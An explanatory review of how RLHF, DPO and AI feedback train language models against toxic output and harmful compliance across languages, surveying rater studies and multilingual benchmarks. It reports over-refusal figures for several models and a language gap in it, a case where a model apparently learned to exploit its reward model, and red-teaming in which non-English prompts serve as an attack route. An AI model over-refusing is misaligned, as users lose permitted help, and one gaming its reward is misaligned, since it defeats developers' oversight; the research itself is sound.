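# Training Language Models Not to Produce Offensive Output with Human Feedback, Language by Language

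## How human feedback trains a model, and what counts as offensive output

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers show people several responses to the same prompt, record which ones they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers often use RLHF to stop a model from producing insults, slurs, hate speech and similar content. Most of the recorded choices concern English text, but people use the same models in many other languages. Developers therefore need to know whether training on English judgements also changes what a model writes in Hindi or Polish, or whether they must gather new judgements for each language.

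### Why a text predictor reproduces insults

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, developers run the model over a vast corpus and adjust its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. They do this by minimising a loss, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) defines as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A slur counts in this average like any other word, so if a slur is the likely continuation of an angry forum post, a model that gives it a low probability has a higher loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this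 as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The web text that language models learn to predict contains plenty of abuse. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran a toxicity classifier over the corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 and over an open replica of it. The classifier flagged 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus and 2.1% of those in the replica, even though OpenAI had already removed a list of offensive forums from its corpus. GPT-2's corpus has about eight million documents, so 4.3% is more than 300,000. It also included at least 4,000 documents that users had shared on r/WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit banned.

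The toxicity of a model's output depends on the prompt as well as the training corpus. Gehman and colleagues had five models continue the first halves of sentences from the web, with 25 continuations per model for each opening. Even with inoffensive openings, the models produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% to 60% of the prompts. Some of the worst openings looked harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a larger model, found that the toxicity of the continuation closely followed the toxicity of the prompt.

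Gehman and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 less toxic by setting the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero. The share of inoffensive prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell only from 48% to 43%. Further pre-training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. A sentence can be hateful without containing any listed word, which is a good reason to collect judgements of whole responses instead of blocking words.

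### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Developers then sample two responses to the same prompt from this model. If someone asks what to say to a neighbour who plays loud music at night, for example, one response might suggest a polite note and the other an insult about the neighbour's nationality. A person reads both and marks the polite suggestion as better. The prompt, the two responses and the mark form one preference pair.

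For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. This is quicker than judging pairs one by one, because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Even in this small, screened group, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The next step turns these choices into a score. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To fit it, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

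$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

They then choose the reward model's parameters so as to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the person preferred ($w$ for "win"), and $y_l$ is the other response ($l$ for "lose"). The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. $D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

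Suppose the reward model scores the polite note 2.0 and the insult 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person will prefer the note. The person did prefer it, so the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the person had chosen the insult, the loss would have been about 1.70, and training would have changed the two scores much more.

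Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The scale therefore has no natural point at which a response becomes offensive. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that their contractors' own example responses average zero, but that is a convention. If both responses in a pair are insulting, one still wins. What the score measures also depends on what the raters were told to value. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, even when a user asked for something harmful, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

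With the reward model fixed, the language model trains against it. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

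$X$ is the collection of training prompts. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the weight on this divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted on, and because the language model may otherwise produce only a few high-scoring answers.

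This objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it up or down according to the score. If the reference model found the note and the insult equally likely, then a score gap of 1.5 makes the note about 20 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.5, and more than three million times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1. The insult becomes rare without ever reaching zero, which limits what anyone can guarantee about the trained model.

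None of these formulas has a term for language. A reward model fitted to English pairs will also score a Korean response, but only testing can show whether that score agrees with Korean readers' judgments. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English.

### Training on the pairs directly

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a training loop in which the language model keeps writing new responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does away with both. They start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives

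$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before. A response's score is now the change in its log-probability since training began, multiplied by $\beta$. At first the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the polite note gains probability relative to the insult.

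Besides the reward model and the sampling, DPO leaves out a constraint. Its derivation assumes that the trained model has the form of the exact solution, but the final loss does not enforce this. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. RLHF moves all the probability to the first answer. DPO's loss is just as low if some of it moves to the third, about which the data contain no information. The example suggests that DPO can train a model to stop producing an insult without determining what the model produces instead.

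Evidence on how DPO compares with PPO in practice is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, in models of up to six billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a later comparison on dialogue data in which GPT-4 judged the PPO model's response better 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, with the rest ties. Part of the problem is that DPO's loss concerns only the gap between two responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) discusses the common finding that the preferred response becomes less likely along with the rejected one, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theorem links a lower DPO loss to a higher expected reward. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via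 Preference Distillation* (2026), iterative DPO, which repeats the cycle with fresh responses, consistently beat the one-pass version.

DPO is nonetheless popular in multilingual research, since it takes little compute and can train on responses from any source. Its weakness for multilingual work is that it trains only on the languages in its dataset. An English dataset contains no Korean responses, so any change in the model's Korean output has to come through parameters that the two languages share.

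In AI feedback, a language model supplies the preference labels instead of a person, sometimes using a written set of criteria. This makes data much cheaper in languages where raters are hard to find, but the result then depends on how well the labelling model works in that language.

### Toxic language and harmful compliance

"Offensive output" covers two behaviours that studies often report together as safety. One is toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or threatening language in a model's own text, and the other is compliance with a harmful request. Either can occur without the other, since a model can politely explain how to poison a colleague or use a slur when answering a question about train times. The two overlap when the request itself invites abuse. For example, in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) collected a Filipino prompt that asks why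 the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education.

Developers use different data to train models against toxic text and against compliance with harmful requests. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used pairs of continuations of the same text, one toxic and one not. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built pairs in 12 European languages from harmful requests, and the preferred response in every pair refuses the request. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a toxicity benchmark in 17 languages, concludes that toxicity and unsafety are related but distinct and need separate solutions. The distinction matters for whether training carries over between languages. Li and colleagues found a good deal of carry-over for toxic continuations,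 but note that earlier work found little for malicious instructions. Pooling the two kinds of study makes these findings look contradictory, though they may not be.

For harmful requests, the usual measure is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely, called the harmful-response rate or, in many papers, the attack success rate. A model can score zero by refusing everything, so over-refusal must be measured too. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a cleaner's question about which products are dangerous to mix. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, report both measures for several open models on prompts in 60 languages. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, did the scoring. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each answered 0.4% of the translated harmful prompts unsafely, but GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%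 of the harmless ones, against 3.5% for Qwen. These over-refusal figures may be somewhat too high, because human checkers in 11 languages agreed that a prompt labelled harmless was harmless only 65% of the time.

Over-refusal can also vary by language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without safety training on harmless prompts that look dangerous, and found that the training reduced usefulness more in most other languages than in English. Data like that built by Krasnodębska and colleagues cannot correct this by itself, because it contains no examples where refusing is wrong.

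### How researchers measure toxicity

The standard test for toxic language comes from Gehman and colleagues. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and a classifier gives every continuation a score between 0 and 1. Two summary figures follow:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{1\le j\le 25} s(y_{ij})$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le 25} s(y_{ij}) \ge 0.5\Big]$$

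$N$ is the number of prompts, $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th continuation of prompt $i$, and $s$ is the classifier's score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50 on inoffensive prompts, compared with 0.75 and 0.87 on toxic prompts.

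Both figures describe the worst of 25 continuations, but readers can easily mistake them for how often a model produces offensive output. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.7, the average is below 0.08, yet the prompt scores 0.7 on the first measure and counts as toxic on the second. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, a toxicity probability of 50% would correspond to about one toxic continuation in 37. This conversion is rough because the real risk varies across prompts. Still, *GLaM* remarks that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for an application.

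The scores nearly always come from Perspective API, a free Google service that counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that others would probably leave the conversation. Gehman and colleagues checked it by hand and agreed with it on 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's text. It relies heavily on swearwords, misses subtler abuse, and overrates the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". Its coverage also limits which languages researchers study. Li and colleagues tested 17 because those were the ones it covered.

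According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will stay active until December 31, 2026, and users moving to another tool will get no direct help. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure. From January 2027, researchers will be unable to score new models with the tool that produced most of the published figures, so comparisons with older results will become harder to trust.

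### Three ways to cover many languages

The cheapest option is to train on English alone and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. Li and colleagues did this with 24,576 English pairs. The approach suits the available data. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. But English pairs are unlikely to teach a model about a slur with no English counterpart, and transfer may be weakest for low-resource languages, which have little text and labelled data for training.

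Developers can instead translate English data. XSafety, a set of harmful queries that *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses for training, is a careful example. Its makers used machine translation to produce 2,800 queries in ten languages, including English, and had professionals proofread the results twice. In a spot check of a tenth of the data, more than 99% passed. Cheaper versions skip the proofreading. *From One to Many* (2024), for example, built its multilingual toxicity prompts by running 600 English sentences through Google Translate.

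Even good translation leaves some problems. Harmful intent sometimes changes or fades in translation, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). In one of those studies, a moderation classifier for Singapore got worse when its builders added naively translated training data. Well-aligned models may also refuse to translate the material because it is harmful by design. To get around these refusals, Neuwinger and colleagues cut the harmful phrases out of a prompt, translate the harmless frame that remains, and fill the gaps in the target language. For some prompts, they insert local groups, events or organisations, which plain translation would not supply.

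The third option is to ask native speakers. Aakanksha and colleagues paid them to write about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. The writers labelled each prompt as a global harm, recognised as harmful almost everywhere, or a local harm, which depends on a particular culture or history. For example, a question about how many detergent capsules would kill a person is global, while the question about the Badjao is local. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. A dataset translated from English is most likely to lack these local prompts.

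Recruiting native speakers for such unpleasant work is slow and expensive, and Lemofouet and colleagues list the shortage of native-language preference data among the main causes of weak safety in low-resource languages. Even Aakanksha and colleagues, whose original prompts came from native speakers, had too few prompts for training. They took 100 per language, had a language model write variations on them, collected responses from two models, and used GPT-4, not native speakers, to choose the better response in each training pair.

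## What developers say they do, in English and in other languages

Developers describe their training in research papers, technical reports and system cards, which are documents released with a model. These sources are good evidence of the training procedure, because the people who wrote them did the work. They are weaker evidence of how well the training worked, because developers choose which tests to publish, often combine several kinds of training before testing, and seldom state how much data they used in each language or what effect it had.

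### How the early raters judged offensive text

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for their ability to notice offensive text. Candidates flagged anything in a set of prompts and responses that might provoke strong negative feelings, and Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags with their own, looking for about 75% agreement. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The people it hired were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia.

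These raters tested the finished models for toxicity by reading their continuations of sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored each continuation 0 if it was not toxic, 1 if it was slightly toxic or if only some people would find it toxic, and 2 if it was clearly toxic. They also rated whether it was more or less toxic than a reader would expect from the opening, and whether it was plausible. Finally, they ranked the continuations by how respectfully and plausibly they completed the sentence.

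When the prompt told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared in both Perspective API's scores and the human ratings. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. This fits its training, in which raters put helpfulness first and the model became better at following instructions, including instructions to produce toxic text. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least toxic in the comparison, but raters found its continuations the least plausible and liked them least.

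The few non-English prompts in InstructGPT's data were in at least 20 languages. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, but some raters used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they did not speak, so some of the non-English feedback was based on translations. The trained model could follow a French request for a story about a time-travelling frog, though it often answered non-English prompts in English. Ouyang and colleagues offer this as an example and did not measure the behaviour.

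Anthropic collected separate data on harm. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and others through the freelancing site Upwork. They asked the workers to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define harm and let the workers rely on intuition, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the lack of checking.

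When Bai and colleagues reviewed their Mechanical Turk workforce, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They later compared their own choices with the workers' and found agreement of about 63%, where chance would give 50%. They had also tried the site's international workers, but spot checks suggested that the quality was considerably lower, so they stayed with Americans, though they did not study the difference systematically. An ordinary decision about quality control can therefore leave one country's residents deciding what counts as offensive.

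Bai and colleagues asked workers to pick the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response, so it tended to get worse. As a result, the data contained many examples of bad behaviour but fewer of a good reply to provocation. They advised others to have raters choose the better response instead. Even so, workers found models trained on both this data and helpfulness data much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone.

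Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, presumably because complying with a bad request looks more helpful than declining it. This matters a great deal for other languages, where the available preference data often covers only general quality.

DeepMind asked raters about specific rules instead of asking an open question about harm. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 rules for its dialogue model Sparrow, including bans on threatening statements and stereotypes. A rater received one rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these judgements for each rule. During reinforcement learning, they added its average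 score to the score from an ordinary preference model.

Specific rules made raters more consistent. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.53 when they were asked about particular harms and 0.37 when they were asked whether the same dialogues were harmful in general. Specific rules also reduced the amount of training data needed. A classifier that scored each rule separately ranked a violating dialogue above a compliant one 81% of the time with half the training data, while a general safety classifier did so 77% of the time with all of it.

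When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it broke that rule in only 8% of conversations. But the training brought no improvement on insults, stereotypes or microaggressions, the kinds of output that matter most here. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to spare the raters distress, Sparrow could find web pages that supported a stereotype, and many of the people who chose between responses had never worked with the rules. The first problem will recur in every language for which a developer recruits raters, because the raters have to read abusive text.

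Meta trained two reward models for the chat version of Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt meant to elicit unsafe behaviour, compared two responses, and chose the safer one according to written guidelines. The categories of unsafe behaviour included hateful activities such as defamation and discrimination. In one supervised example, the prompt is a request for a brutal "roast" full of swearing, and the annotator wrote a reply that declines and offers constructive feedback instead.

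Annotators also recorded whether each response was safe in absolute terms, which a comparison alone does not capture. Both responses were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Neither was safe in the other 35%, so even the preferred response was unsafe in about a third of the pairs. The resulting safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of the pairs where they had rated one response significantly better, but on only 55.3% of the pairs where they saw almost no difference.

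On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language about different groups, the share of toxic outputs from the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 24.60% to 0.01% in the finished version. Meta cannot credit the whole drop to human preferences, because it also trained the model on example answers and on responses the model had written after a reminder to be safe. In their discussion of safety benchmarks, Meta's developers also acknowledge that a model with a near-zero score on one benchmark can still fail elsewhere.

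In this work, Meta treated other languages mainly as a security problem. Its guidelines list non-English text, along with misspelling and role play, as an "attack vector", a way for users to trick the model. More than 350 people tried to make the model produce unsafe output, some with non-English prompts, but all of these exercises targeted its English output. They did not cover, for example, an insult in Polish during a Polish conversation. The pre-training data was 89.7% English, and German, the next largest identified language, made up 0.17%. *Llama 2* therefore warns that the model may not be suitable for use in other languages.

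### Constitutions and crowd workers in 2026

Anthropic had already begun to rely less on human judgements of harm with *Constitutional AI* (2022). Its researchers used human feedback to make a model helpful and AI feedback, guided by a "constitution" of written principles, to make it harmless. This method spares raters much of the distressing reading that limited Sparrow's data, and a developer can apply the same principles to text in any language that the labelling model handles well.

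Written principles remain central to Anthropic's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with the values in Claude's constitution. The January 2026 version of the constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This is nearly the opposite of Sparrow's design, in which each rule was short enough for a rater to check without context. Explanations may help a model deal with an insult that nobody listed, but they probably also make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a response broke a rule.

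According to the card, workers hired through data platforms still help improve Anthropic's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its passage on them covers fair pay and safe working conditions, but not their number, where they live or which languages they read. The card also notes that Claude usually replies in the user's language and that output quality varies by language.

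The 2022 papers give enough detail to estimate that a few dozen people in one or two regions shaped what a model was trained to treat as offensive, but the 2026 card does not. Its description of crowd work would be accurate whether Anthropic employed many Tamil raters or none. It is also unclear how the work was divided between people and AI feedback, since "preference selection" could mean a large or small share of the harmlessness labels.

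### One pass of the work for a single language

In *Okapi*, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) repeated the process in Telugu and 25 other languages, using supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, with a separate reward model for each language. Telugu has about 95 million speakers but supplies only about 0.02% of the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. *Okapi* shows how the steps work outside English, but its models were trained to follow instructions and not specifically to avoid offensive output, so a safety project would have to add that goal.

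A safety project starts with a list of categories that defines what counts as offensive, such as Sparrow's rules or Meta's risk categories. A Telugu project would need to add local slurs and insults based on caste or region. Lai and colleagues had no such list because they did not rank responses for offensiveness.

**Gathering prompts.** Lai and colleagues started with 52,000 English instructions that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples. They generated 106,000 more in the same way and had ChatGPT translate all of them into each language. They also had it translate the example answers, rather than write new ones in Telugu, because they feared that its errors and toxic content would be worse outside English. A safety project would also need prompts that invite abuse, like those Meta's annotators wrote.

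The researchers fine-tuned a base model on the 52,000 translated examples and had it write four responses to each of another 42,000 instructions. ChatGPT then translated the instructions and responses into English and ranked the translated responses for correctness, coherence and naturalness. No Telugu speaker took part in the ranking. The preference labels were therefore AI feedback, although the paper's title refers to human feedback.

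Ranking in English suited the researchers' purposes because ChatGPT worked better in English, but it is a serious weakness when judging offensive language. A translator may render a contemptuous form of address as a plain "you", and the reward model then gets no signal that the original was rude. The score for naturalness also partly reflects ChatGPT's English rather than the Telugu response.

Lai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the rankings for each language, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the language model on the remaining 64,000 instructions. This step needs little adaptation for Telugu, because almost all the difficulty is in the prompts and the labels.

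Lai and colleagues had ChatGPT translate three sets of multiple-choice questions, on school science, common sense and academic subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally scored better than those trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and low-resource languages were harder. These multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a model insults people. A safety project would have to measure toxic language and compliance with harmful requests in Telugu, preferably with native speakers checking the scores.

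Measuring over-refusal in Telugu would also require new prompts. Meta tested Llama 2 on 210 harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". A literal translation may no longer look dangerous, or may make no sense. Telugu has its own harmless phrases that contain alarming words, and a Telugu speaker would have to find them.

Okapi's data has stayed in use longer than its models. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, published in July 2026, uses Okapi's 42,000 comparisons per language. The method trains on several languages with plenty of data, then adapts to a new one with as few as 100 examples per training stage. If this worked for offensive language, a developer could afford to have native speakers label every example. But 100 pairs can contain only a small part of a language's abusive vocabulary, and the resulting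 responses are scored by reward models rather than by human readers.

### Training 23 languages together

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) at Cohere's research lab trained one model on many languages at once. They started from Aya 23, an eight-billion-parameter model that had supervised fine-tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. They suspected that later models without preference training had outperformed Okapi because Okapi relied heavily on translation, so they designed their preference pairs to discourage text that sounded translated.

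Cohere researchers machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages. For each prompt, one Cohere model wrote an English response, which the researchers translated, and a more multilingual Cohere model wrote a response directly in the target language. Cohere's reward model ranked the translated response lower 91% of the time. Training on these pairs therefore mostly taught the model to avoid the style of machine translation, which is valuable to readers but has little to do with insults.

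Dang and colleagues then varied the number of languages in the training data. They compared DPO with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that is simpler than PPO and, like PPO, trains on fresh responses from the model. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's responses against those of the original Aya 23. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the trained model won and lost, averaged over all 23 languages; the rest were ties.

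| Training data | DPO: won / lost | RLOO: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 |

Preference training on English alone slightly improved the model's results in other languages. With RLOO, the model won 46.3% and lost 39.3% of comparisons in the 22 languages not used in that training. Training on English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese helped more, and the model won 54.9% and lost 35.5% of comparisons in the other 18 languages. DPO transferred much less, with a margin of only 3.8 percentage points in those 18 languages.

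These results support collecting data for several languages, rather than only for English or for every language. With RLOO, moving from five languages to 23 brought no further gain on this test, although it did help on a separate summarisation task. With DPO, adding languages kept helping on average, but when the total amount of data stayed fixed, the model's win rate in English fell from 52.0% with English-only data to 44.5% with 23 languages.

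A developer should be careful about applying this to offensive output. The judge compared general quality on 200 instructions per language, and the test set's makers deliberately avoided culturally specific instructions, so local harms are almost certainly missing. No native speaker ranked the training pairs. Dang and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time across the 23 languages, but both models could miss the same insults.

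The longest run also points to a risk in relying on one reward model for many languages. With 230,000 prompts, the RLOO model got significantly worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to exploit the reward model in languages where the scores were less reliable. If so, adding a language in which the reward model is weak could make the language model worse, because training would push it towards bad answers that the reward model scores highly.

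## Who finds what offensive: studies of raters across languages and cultures

Preference training teaches a model what its raters dislike, so the result depends on who the raters are and how much they agree. Some researchers have asked native speakers to write prompts that would offend people in their own community. Others have shown the same text to people in several countries and compared their ratings. People disagree often enough, even within one country, that a developer has to decide whose judgement to follow.

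### Harms that outsiders miss

Aakanksha and colleagues had native speakers write harmful prompts from a list of nine categories of harm, including hate speech, discrimination and profanity. The speakers labelled each prompt as a global or local harm, recorded its dialect and translated it into English without using Google Translate. The researchers published the prompts as the Aya Red-teaming dataset.

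Local knowledge helps raters judge the Filipino question about why the Badjao should not receive an education. Aakanksha and colleagues explain that the Philippine education system has left out this indigenous group. A rater who knows this can see that the question asks for a defence of an existing injustice. A rater elsewhere might take it for a puzzling question about school policy and prefer whichever response lists the most reasons.

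In another example from the writers' guidelines, calling a baby a "little monkey" is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian. The guidelines also class a Punjabi question about the best way to consume marijuana as local, because many countries allow the drug. That question concerns law more than offence, so the local label covers more than differences in what people find insulting.

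Many writers also misapplied the label, and the guidelines warn them to think about it for longer. The share of local prompts varied widely between languages, and it may therefore partly reflect how each group of writers understood the question. It also does not measure how often such prompts occur in real use, because the writers invented them on request.

*RTP-LX*, a larger collection by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, covers 28 languages with about 1,100 prompts each. Professional translators adapted 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which come mostly from American discussions. They could swap in local references, such as Toussaint Louverture for George Washington in prompts for Haitian readers. For each language other than English, the researchers added 50 to 100 prompts written for its culture. These had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English, and capable of leading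 to output that would offend a native speaker. One Thai prompt asks about the role of a monarch in a country. It looks like a school question, but many Thais revere the royal family, and criticising it can bring legal trouble.

De Wynter and colleagues checked the toxic prompts in all 28 languages against an existing list of toxic words. The list flagged only 24% of them on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai, and even fewer of the culture-specific prompts.

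Three native speakers per language then rated every prompt for overall toxicity and for seven specific harms. Their agreement averaged 0.62 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. This is high for judgements of offence, but the raters had detailed guidelines and a "uniform value system" to consult when in doubt. Some of the agreement probably comes from these shared instructions, much as specific rules made Sparrow's raters more consistent.

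In May 2024, de Wynter and colleagues also asked ten language models to grade the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the human raters, but its agreement with them was about 0.22 lower than their agreement with one another. All the models did poorly on microaggressions and bias, which depend on context. A developer who uses AI feedback to save money in a new language is therefore most likely to miss subtle insults, which are what native speakers are most useful for catching.

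### One language, several countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) avoided translation by comparing how people in different countries rated the same English posts. They gathered 1,580 posts for their dataset, CREHate, and recruited 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country marked each post as hateful or not, and the majority answer became that country's label.

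The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. For pairs of countries, the average was 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

To see how much of this disagreement came from nationality, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 ratings of each post. The random groups agreed about 81% of the time, which means they disagreed on about 19 posts in 100. Pairs of national groups disagreed on about 21 on average, and the Singaporean and South African groups disagreed on 26. Nationality has an effect, but most of the disagreement appears even when the groups are random.

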